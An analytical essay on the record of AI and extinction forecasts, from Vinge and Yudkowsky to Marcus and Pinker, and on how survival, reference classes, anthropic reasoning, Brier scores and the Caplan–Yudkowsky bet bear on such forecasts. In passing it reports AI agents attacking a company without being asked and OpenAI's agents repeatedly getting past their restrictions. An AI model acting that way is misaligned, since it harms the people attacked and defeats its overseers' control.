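Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". That deadline passed in March 2023, when the best AI was GPT-4, so that version of the forecast failed. But Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for three decades, and he added a more careful range. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so this version is still open.

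Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single brain cells did far more computing than most people believed, which could put the machines of the day ten orders of magnitude behind. Vinge wrote that if the minority were right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever "wake up". Few forecasters say in advance, as he did, what would show them to be wrong. Hardware kept improving well past that date, which fits Vinge's forecast but doesn't confirm it, since a superhuman machine would need more than powerful hardware.

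Vinge called physical extinction "one possibility" for the end of the human era and thought that others might be worse. For example, people could survive much as animals survive among us, with no say in their own future.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in a much larger set of forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature dating from the 1950s onwards. Of these, 95 included a forecast of when machines would match human thinking, and Armstrong and Sotala assigned each forecast a single median date.

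The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested an old joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it. They reported that experts' forecasts contradicted one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from forecasts that had already failed.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The finding is still popular, but it is not a valid reason to dismiss experts.

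The error does not affect the clustering at 15 to 25 years, but the choice of forecasts might. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts by individuals from a version of the collection and found that 46 came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people one enthusiast interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky belonged to the circle of futurists and co-founded the institute that ran the search. Armstrong and Sotala apparently counted the whole 1972 survey as one prediction. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that optimists are also more likely to become AI researchers and to get their forecasts published, although the group still thinks such forecasts can be fairly informative.

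The collection has only three forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, so it also contradicts the idea that researchers have promised it continuously since the 1950s. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did one narrow job for a company, such as checking orders for computers. Senior researchers were already warning in 1984 that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter".

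Forecasters also have not simply kept repeating "twenty years". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in 2025 that people once expected AGI to take many decades and now mostly expect it in between a few years and twenty. The shorter dates could turn out wrong too.

### Predictions of danger

Elon Musk was one of the first prominent people to put a short deadline on danger from AI. In November 2014 he wrote on the website Edge, in a comment that soon disappeared, that there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. He didn't say what would count. By November 2024 no AI had caused a disaster of the kind he seemed to have in mind, so the forecast failed on any natural reading. The attack on Hugging Face came about twenty months after the ten years were up, and it killed nobody.

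Yudkowsky's early forecasts were more specific, and two that gave dates have failed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects several of them to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates special weight. Until at least 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. He wanted a superintelligence to arrive first because he thought nothing else could prevent this. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

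In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write a program that could improve itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating the importance of computing power and data. Neither set a deadline for his predictions, but AI has since improved largely through enormous amounts of computing power and data, which favours Hanson. But Hanson also praised CYC, a project that Garfinkel now considers a dead end.

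Yudkowsky had no time to check Garfinkel's post before publication. He had already disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, but according to Garfinkel this was mainly because he had been slow to see the danger of misaligned AI, not because his dates had been wrong. Some readers objected that it was unfair to hold ideas he had at twenty against him, and compared it to digging up someone's bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that most people who write bad school essays don't then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent the disaster they describe. Garfinkel's reply seems right, and the 1999 forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view, except that it concerns a different technology.

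Garfinkel admits that he picked the examples because they were bad, and that a full list would look better. One commenter argued that a mixed record comes with working in a new field, and that cautious researchers look more reliable only because they never make a big claim. Yudkowsky could have been early to see an important problem and still be a poor judge of its probability, so his record is a reason to study his arguments without adopting his probability estimates.

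In one of his more recent remarks, he said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten", according to Big Think. Those children are now three or four, and most American ones will start kindergarten in the autumn of 2028. If they are all alive then, that would not prove him wrong, because he gave them a fair chance of surviving, though critics will probably call the remark a failed prediction of doom. Their survival would count against him only to the extent that other people had thought it more likely than he did.

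### The sceptics of the 1960s

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in 1965, in a report for RAND called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". AI researchers mostly ignored him, and those who replied often misrepresented him. By the 1970s they had discovered for themselves that programs which worked on carefully simplified problems were not much use on real ones. Muehlhauser expected little from a continental philosopher's critique of AI, but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the AI methods of his day, and for roughly the right reasons.

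Dreyfus also claimed too much. He often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant only a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. In a talk about his study with Sotala, Stuart Armstrong paired Dreyfus with the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 and hoped to get close to human-level AI in a few months. Nine years later, Dreyfus thought AI had almost reached its limit.

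Other sceptics made claims that held up because they were more modest. An official American committee concluded in 1966 that machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect", and such translation stayed out of reach for decades. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single part had a simple job and groups of parts worked together. That description fits modern neural networks well. Two years later he wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two, which also proved correct.

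The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Muehlhauser objects that human brains are intelligent without breaking the theorem, so it is hard to see why machines could not be.

### What language models would not do

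The most prominent recent sceptics made similar mistakes about language models. In June 2022 Steven Pinker, Gary Marcus and others argued by email with Scott Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about whether making the models bigger would make them more intelligent. Aaronson recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) that the sceptics were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

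One mistaken prediction concerned simple addition. Marcus had correctly observed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that bigger models would get it right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 appeared nine months later and could do it easily. Alexander now points out that OpenAI has announced that an unreleased model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids.

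In 2023 Pinker noted that the chatbots of the day could not work out that somebody who was alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Whether he was right to doubt this depends on the measure. METR's time horizon has doubled every few months, which is exponential growth, while Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about the same number of points each year, which is linear. These examples come from Alexander, who was attacking Pinker and had a motive to choose the worst ones, but Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated language models.

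Pinker has made other claims that are hard to test. In Air Mail's *Last Enlightenment Man*, he said that language models' tendency to make things up is "built into the architecture". If so, it should never disappear completely, but the claim would fit a model that invented one fact a year as well as one that invented ten a day, and only the higher rate would cause much trouble.

Marcus drew up a longer list of weaknesses in the summer of 2025 but did not publish it until 2026, so nobody could hold him to it in between. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he complains that language models often failed to tell the time, count letters or follow the rules of chess. He found hardly any field in which they truly worked without human help, and saw little sign of AI outdoing professionals except in menial work "like autocomplete for coding".

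Part of Marcus's view soon looked out of date. Within a year, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company without anybody asking them to, and Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote most of its code. His view about science was better supported, since the original researchers rejected both results in Kirgis and colleagues' test of AI agents.

He predicted in his list that nobody would solve all of these problems and put the solutions into products within three years, by summer 2028. He may well be right, partly because a single unsolved problem would be enough to make the forecast correct, even if AI had by then taken over most of the work of AI research.

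### The verdicts of 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 after promoting it heavily, and many users were disappointed. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

Neither verdict followed from the evidence. *AI 2027* had predicted superintelligence at the end of 2027 or later, so a disappointing product in 2025 could not show whether the prediction was right. Progress had not stopped either. Within nine months METR had measured a time horizon more than four times as long as GPT-5's, and by September 2026 OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models because its agents kept getting past their restrictions.

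Sacks and Krishnan were wrong to treat the question of whether AGI was imminent in 2025 as closed, though they could still turn out to be right that it was not. Researchers do not agree that anyone has built AGI, and neither man said how soon it would have to arrive to count as "imminent".

Some of the people they were criticising also drew strong conclusions from GPT-5. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* draws on interviews with twenty people who study or campaign on AI safety. Most of those who discussed dates had moved their predictions slightly later over the previous year, and one said, "Thank God we have more time". Kokotajlo called the two officials' statements "deranged and/or dishonest". That December, his own team moved its predicted dates later, and in April it moved them earlier again. Stuart Russell said the case for worry "isn't about imminence". That is true of his own argument,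 but Coxon's warning about the end of the decade is about imminence.

### How the two records compare

The table leaves out the disputed Minsky quotation, and Turing's remark about the next millennium, which nobody alive will be able to check.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Failed; happened about 30 years late |
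| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any human work | 1980 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Failed |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | The AI methods of the day will not produce general intelligence | None | Right so far |
| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology that destroys humanity by default | 2010 | Failed |
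| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His team builds an AI that surpasses people | 2020 | Failed |
| Musk, 2014 | Serious danger from AI | 2024 | Failed, though vague |
| Alexander, 2022 | Bigger models stop making GPT-3's mistakes | None | Met |
| Pinker, 2022 | They go on making them | None | Failed |
| Marcus, 2025 | Language models' main weaknesses not all solved | Summer 2028 | Open |
| Sacks and Krishnan, 2025 | Imminent AGI already "proven wrong" | None | Premature |

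Believers and sceptics both relied too heavily on what the machines of their day could do. The early optimists saw a program solve a small problem and assumed that programs would soon solve large ones, which critics in the 1980s called the first-step fallacy. Pinker saw GPT-3 fail at a sum and assumed that its successors would fail too. People on both sides also sounded much surer than their evidence justified.

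The believers were mostly wrong about dates, which they always set too early. Several of the things they predicted did eventually happen, including a computer becoming chess champion. The recent sceptics were mostly wrong about what machines could do, and some of their claims were disproved in less than a year. Sceptics did better when they criticised a particular method, as Dreyfus did, or limited their claim to the near future, as the translation committee did.

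The believers' mistakes are also easier to identify, because believers usually gave dates. Few sceptics did, and somebody who says only that AGI is not close can be right every year until it arrives. Marcus approvingly quotes a critic who says that the doomers' forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". A list of dated forecasts will tend to give that impression, since the sceptics' undated doubts have no deadline by which to be proved wrong.

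Very few of these forecasts were about extinction. Simon, Good and Minsky predicted what machines would be able to do, and their failures are evidence about how well people can predict when AI will advance. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is the only one in the table that gave a date for a technology its author expected to kill everyone. It failed because the technology never arrived, so his other claim, that people could not have survived it, remains untested.

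## What failed predictions prove about the next one

Many people have predicted the end of civilisation, and it has not happened. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade with earlier warnings from eminent people. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close and "cannot be evaded". The American ambassador Joseph Grew called war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war.

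Big Think quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Paul Ehrlich, asking "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before you suspect your reason for expecting it was wrong. The article argues that anyone who predicts doom should name the date on which they will admit their mistake.

A careful version of this argument says that old failures should make us less trusting of a persuasive case for doom, not that they make a new disaster impossible. Wells and Ehrlich convinced many intelligent people. If unsound warnings have often been as convincing as today's, we should start with a low estimate of the danger and want more than a good argument before raising it. *On AI Doom*, a 2026 essay that takes the danger seriously, concedes this much and quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who observed that earlier generations had also predicted decline, "with just as much apparent reason".

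### Which past cases to count

Turning the record into a probability requires a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI has no useful one. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried several reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) and estimated the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within fifty years of its arrival.

| What AI is compared with | Average estimate | Range |
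|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 4% | 0.6% to 6% |
| The arrival of a more capable species | 7% | 0 to 67% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. The figure for asteroids and supernovas is tiny because scientists can estimate how often they strike, and the rate is low. But an AI, unlike an asteroid, might respond to what people do to stop it.

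No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate for inventions depends heavily on a starting assumption. Freitas-Groff uses a standard one, which amounts to adding half a disaster and half a safe case to the record:

estimated chance = 0.5 ÷ (number of safe cases + 1)

Seven safe cases give about 6%, and eighty give about 0.6%. These are roughly the ends of his range, which depends on whether he counts broad categories of threatening invention or individual inventions. The choice also affects whether the record can refute a figure like Hubinger's. If seven inventions had each had a 10% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had a 48% chance of surviving them all. With eighty, the chance would have been about 1 in 4,600.

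If you apply the same formula to doomsday predictions and count a hundred that failed and none that came true, the next has about a 0.5% chance of coming true. But *On AI Doom* looks for cases in which experts feared extinction for a long time, as some now do with AI, and finds only one, nuclear weapons. The Large Hadron Collider doesn't qualify, because the public panicked that the particle accelerator would create a black hole but physicists did not. With one case and no extinction so far, the formula gives 25%, which mainly shows that one case is too few to learn much from.

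The comparison with a more capable species is closest to what many worried people have in mind. About half of all species of megafauna, large animals such as mammoths, died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only precedent, the estimate is 50%. But there are seven other species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions they caused. The average is 6% over all eight species and 0.1% over about 450 species of primate. The primate average seems too low, since a superintelligence would by definition be exceptional. On the other hand, engineers design AI and have some influence over its goals, whereas mammoths had no such influence over humans.

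Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep responding with a new comparison. Freitas-Groff agrees that this happens but thinks the exercise still shows which comparison someone has to accept to reach a high or low estimate. Most of his comparisons do not support a chance of extinction above 50%. His estimates of the share of human resources that AI might come to control are much higher than his extinction estimates, averaging 16% to 26%. The record of past cases gives some reason to doubt MIRI's near-certainty, but it cannot rule out a risk of several per cent unless you have already decided that AI is more like an asteroid than a new species.

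### Alexander on coffee and false alarms

In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attacked a cruder version of the argument. Somebody had suggested that fears about AI were like past fears about coffee, which turned out to be safe. Alexander compared this to arguing that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut were fish, AI must also be a kind of fish. He added that the fears about coffee were not foolish, because monarchs worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them.

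Alexander's main objection is that people have also worried too little. They were slow to recognise the dangers of tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To infer that a new fear is probably groundless, you would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anybody has shown this or could.

Appeals to human psychology have the same problem. *Big Think* suggests that evolution has made people see doom where there is none. *On AI Doom* describes the opposite tendency, to dismiss whatever is hard to imagine. In 2019 the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks in its stockpile, and experts estimated it would need 3.5 billion in a severe respiratory outbreak. The officials in charge asked for $1 billion, mostly for anthrax and smallpox vaccines, and Congress gave them $700 million.

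How much an example proves also depends on how it was chosen. Alexander imagines a person arguing that Russia will beat Ukraine because it has good tanks. The tanks are almost no evidence if this person went looking for Russian advantages, because any large army has some strengths. They are slightly better evidence if the person picked one aspect of the war at random and Russia happened to be ahead. A list of failed prophecies is similarly weak evidence if its author was looking for failures. Alexander admits that his own side argues this way too. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That story shows what nobody disputed, that experts can be wrong about what is impossible.

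Alexander is right that one false alarm proves nothing, but his post does not refute the careful version of the argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a hundred proposed dangers is real, and that experts raise the alarm for 90% of the real ones and 30% of the others. Their alarm then raises the chance that a danger is real from 1% to about 3%. It is good evidence, but most alarms are still false because so few proposed dangers are real. Someone who argues for a much higher figure has to show that real dangers are more common than this, or that the case for AI risk is better than the cases that failed.

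Sceptics can also object that his examples of disasters that did happen, including the Black Death and AIDS, killed a great many people but not everybody. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which puts the chance of one at about 2% a year. Human extinction has never happened. That seems to favour the sceptics, but if it had happened, nobody would be alive to record it.

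Failed warnings may do more to discredit the people who gave them than to show that the danger isn't real. Marcus fears that exaggeration by today's doomers will lead people to ignore warnings when true AGI arrives, as the villagers ignored the boy who cried wolf. The boy's false alarms showed that he was unreliable, but they gave the villagers hardly any evidence about whether a wolf would come.

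### What a few safe years show

A year without extinction counts against a forecast only to the extent that the forecast gave extinction a high probability in that year. To work out how much it counts, we need the hazard rate, which is the chance of extinction in a given year if it has not already happened.

Take Hubinger's minimum of 10% and spread the risk evenly over ten years. Humanity must then have a 90% chance of surviving the whole period, so each year's survival chance is the tenth root of 0.9:

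yearly hazard = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

chance of three safe years = 0.9^(3/10) ≈ 0.97

Compare this with a rival theory on which AI poses no risk at all, so that three safe years are certain. Suppose you start by thinking the two theories equally likely. After three safe years, your belief in the 10% theory should be:

0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 1) ≈ 49%

Your belief has barely moved, because both theories made three safe years likely. If one theory instead gave extinction a 90% chance within five years, the yearly hazard would be about 37%, and the chance of three safe years would be only 25%. Your belief in that theory should then fall from 50% to 20%.

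Starting beliefs also matter. Someone who was 90% sure of the second theory would still be 69% sure after three safe years and 47% sure after all five. A committed believer can therefore hold on for a while after a missed deadline without being irrational, but people who were undecided have good reason to stop listening.

For the same reason, Mueller's examples are only limited evidence against Hubinger. Wells, Grew and Morgenthau wrote as if the outcome were certain. A long list of failures counts heavily against forecasts like theirs, but it is unsurprising when forecasters give each disaster a one in ten chance. If ten independent forecasters each gave a different disaster a 90% chance, and their estimates were right, the chance that none of the disasters would happen is one in ten billion. If each had correctly said 10%, that chance is 35%.

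A constant hazard is also unrealistic, since hardly anyone thinks AI was as dangerous in 2026 as it would be after people built a superintelligence. If the hazard instead roughly doubled each year, the yearly chances for the 90% forecast would be about 7%, 14%, 26%, 45% and 70%, so most of the danger would come at the end.

| Forecast | Hazard | Chance of three safe years | Belief after three safe years | Belief after the whole period |
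|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | Constant | 0.97 | 49% | 47% |
| 10% in ten years | Roughly doubles each year | 0.999 | 50% | 47% |
| 90% in five years | Constant | 0.25 | 20% | 9% |
| 90% in five years | Roughly doubles each year | 0.59 | 37% | 9% |

If a forecast says the risk will rise over time, surviving the early years is weaker evidence against it than if the risk were constant. By the deadline, it no longer matters how the risk was spread over the years, and survival is strong evidence against a forecast that gave a 90% chance of extinction. Forecasters who say only afterwards that they always expected the danger to come late can look like they are making excuses. They can avoid that suspicion by saying in advance how they expect the risk to grow.

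Safe years do not test a conditional claim until its condition is met. If a sealed bottle is labeled deadly, ten years in which nobody opens it are no evidence of whether the label is right. Soares's claim is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, so a decade without one would count only against people who expected it soon. A decade in which people lived safely alongside one would be very strong evidence that he was wrong.

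Michael Vermeer of RAND, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each rests on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events will lead to everyone's death. His complaint is fair if the forecasters offer nothing else to test. But sceptics also cannot count years in which the forecasts went untested as evidence for their own view.

*Big Think* can therefore reasonably demand a date from someone who says that everybody will probably be dead by 2030. The demand makes less sense for Hubinger, whose 10% estimate could be right even if he expects to be alive in 2036. He could reasonably say how far he would lower that estimate if certain things had not happened by 2036. Soares could name the findings that would change his mind about superintelligence, with or without a date.

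### Extinctions that nobody could have recorded

No one could look back on human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this distorts our estimates of dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Observers can live only on planets that have escaped destruction, so they will systematically underestimate how common such disasters are. If they are right, our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

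In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. On average, 50 of 100 such planets would have an eruption in one period, and people would survive on 5 of them. With the 50 planets that had no eruption, that makes 55 planets with people still alive, and only 5 of them, or one in 11, have had an eruption. People on those 55 planets might conclude that eruptions are 5.5 times rarer than they are.

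The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this reasoning leaves out an important piece of evidence, human survival. If eruptions were that common and that deadly, people would probably not have lasted long enough to examine a long geological record.

Suppose people have survived 11 periods with one eruption and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% or one in 11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if eruptions are rare. Given that they survived, finding one eruption in the record is about four times as likely if eruptions are common. Together, these facts favour the theory that eruptions are rare by about 72 to one. Ćirković and his colleagues are right about the factor of four, but on Thomas's analysis they neglect the factor of 280.

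Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history and was never in danger herself. She could have found that everyone on Earth had died, but they survived, so she concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same geological facts. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason for that to change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

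People who find the anthropic shadow convincing may be thinking of survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are not evidence about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians anyway. If he instead chose ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, he would have excellent evidence that it works. Thomas argues that we shouldn't assume we are like the centenarians the researcher sought out. He acknowledges that his full argument depends on disputed principles about how people should reason when they don't know who or where they are, but he makes a good case that survival counts as evidence. If someone predicted extinction by 2030 and we were still here in 2031, they could not dismiss the failure by saying that only survivors can ask about it.

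Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use survival to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that scientists have not yet discovered. Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is:

e^(−μt)

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" estimates the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, based on how long humans have already survived. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the paper concludes that a risk that high is almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the real risk is probably lower. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000.

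Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether observation selection could bias their result. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any scientists will find a long history behind them, however high the risk of extinction. In the simplest model, this raises the upper limits on natural extinction risk by less than a factor of two, even if science develops extremely slowly. This is because, if extinction were common, the few species that produced scientists would mostly have done so early, and those scientists would find a short history. The limits would not hold if science always took a very long and nearly fixed time to develop, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because chance plays a part in almost everything that evolves. Thomas thinks the evidence needed no correction, so on either view the natural risk is very small.

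But the calculation assumes that we face the same dangers as our ancestors, or smaller ones. Nobody had nuclear weapons or AI for nearly all of those 200,000 years, so surviving them says almost nothing about either. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to newer dangers gives much weaker limits:

| Danger | Safe years so far | Yearly extinction risk that survival makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 200,000 | More than 1 in 87,000 |
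| Nuclear weapons | 81 | More than about 1 in 36 |
| AI at least as capable as GPT-4 | 3.5 | More than about 1 in 2 |
| Superintelligence | 0 | No limit |

Nobody seriously thinks that GPT-4 had a 50% chance of killing everyone each year. We know the risk was lower because we have studied what GPT-4 can do, not because we survived it. We have not yet lived through any years with superintelligence, so humanity's long history cannot show that the risk from it is low, nor does it support the view that the risk is high.

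### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also fail because people acted on it, as they did with the ozone layer. Such a self-defeating prediction covers both what will happen if people do nothing and what will happen if they act. Suppose a warning puts the chance of disaster at 80% without action and 5% with it, and you think it is as likely to be right as a rival theory that there was never any danger. When no disaster follows, your belief in the warning should fall from 50% to 17% if nobody acted, but only to 49% if people did. A safe outcome after a serious response is therefore very weak evidence against the warning, and it doesn't support the warning either.

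Other evidence has to settle the matter. For the ozone layer, the evidence came from measurements. For the German forests in Ulrich's prediction, it came from the timing of the clean-up, and for the year 2000 bug, from countries that had done little to prepare.

A failed prediction is much easier to judge when the feared cause occurs anyway. Palladium describes how, after the First World War, fear that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilisation helped to create the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. If there had been no second war, the League's supporters could have claimed that they had saved civilisation. But the war happened and civilisation survived, so the warning was wrong whatever the League achieved.

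Nuclear weapons are harder to judge. *On AI Doom* gives credit to the enormous diplomatic effort against their spread, and points out that the world still came close to nuclear war a couple of times. These near misses suggest that the danger was real, because the early steps of a disaster actually took place. But we can't tell from them how much of our survival we owe to diplomats and how much to luck.

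Other fears fade because scientists investigate them. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, then calculated that it would not. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They replaced the pause with safety rules a year later, when the evidence suggested that the risks were fairly low. The pause may have prevented nothing, but it did little harm and was sensible while the risks were unknown. These cases are neither failed prophecies nor disasters that warnings averted.

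The excuse that "our warning worked" is easy to abuse, because it lets a forecaster claim success whether or not the disaster happens. Readers can guard against this by checking the excuse against the forecaster's own theory. If somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and everybody lived, MIRI could not consistently credit a two-week pause at OpenAI. If governments had instead stopped anyone from building one, MIRI could reasonably say that people had taken its advice, though this would not show that the advice was necessary.

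Critics can also misuse a safe outcome, by citing it as proof that the precautions were a waste of money. Both sides would find it harder to misuse the outcome if forecasters said beforehand which actions would be enough to prevent the disaster. Ehrlich did so when he wrote that no crash programme could prevent the famines of the 1970s, so he cannot use better farming to excuse his failed prediction. Coxon warns that people will die "if we don't change what we're doing", but AI companies change what they are doing every month. Unless he says now how large a change he means, he could always find some change to credit in 2031.

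## How to score a forecast of extinction

Weather forecasters can compare their records without arguing about excuses, because each forecast gets a number once the day is over. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Philip Tetlock used the same approach to test political experts. He made them state exactly what would happen and by when, then waited to see whether they were right. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that all humans will die.

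### Why a forecast of zero always wins

Suppose three people forecast human extinction by 2036.

| Probability given | Score if people survive | Score if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If the true chance of an event is 10%, then over many such cases a person who says 10% would average a Brier score of 0.09, and a person who says zero would average 0.10, which is slightly worse. Forecasters like the rule because it rewards honest forecasts. But if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so whenever someone can work out the scores, the person who said zero will have a perfect one.

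A different scoring formula doesn't help. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens. That would be a strong deterrent in a weather forecasting contest, but after extinction nobody is left to impose the penalty.

The score still fairly penalizes someone who gave extinction a 90% chance by 2036, since they score 0.81 if humanity is alive in 2037. But scoring can only expose people who worried too much. It also hardly separates moderate forecasts, since after survival a 10% forecast scores 0.01 and a 1% forecast scores 0.0001. Economists and forecasting researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that produce a result while people are still alive to see it.

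### Bets in which the optimist pays first

An ordinary bet on the end of the world has the same flaw, because anyone who bet on it would be dead before they could collect. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, avoided this problem by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance, in January 2017. If AI that nobody controls has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

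Yudkowsky wrote the detailed terms, which Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even after a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. Under the terms, he also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI they control to end the world. People who seem to be alive count as alive, and nobody may argue that we are living in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving us. The debt passes to the bettors' heirs.

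The terms imply a break-even probability. At a real interest rate of 2%, meaning 2% above inflation, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years. Let p be the chance that the world ends first, so that Caplan gets nothing back. The bet is fair when the expected repayment equals what the money would otherwise be worth:

200 × (1 − p) = 100 × 1.02^13 ≈ 129

p ≈ 35%

The bet favors Yudkowsky on average if the chance of extinction is above 35%, and Caplan if it is below. This break-even probability depends heavily on the interest rate. It is 50% at a rate of 0% and roughly zero at 5.5%, because at that higher rate $100 would double by 2030 anyway. Caplan therefore described the wager as primarily a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%.

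Caplan thinks Yudkowsky's fear is fanciful, but somebody who put the chance of doom by 2030 at 10% should have taken Caplan's side too. To identify people who put the risk just over 10%, he would have had to ask for about $144 back instead of $200. That is only $14 more than he could have had without betting. If the real interest rate had turned out to be 3%, his $100 would have grown to $147 without the bet, which is more than the $144 repayment.

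Taking the money is also weaker evidence of belief than it looks. If a bank would lend Yudkowsky $100 at a real rate of 2%, he would owe $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and neither the bank nor Caplan could collect after the end of the world. A pessimist with good credit would therefore do better to borrow from a bank. Yudkowsky also said he was trying to keep the world in existence by exploiting Caplan's record of never having lost a public bet, a motive that the terms required Caplan to announce.

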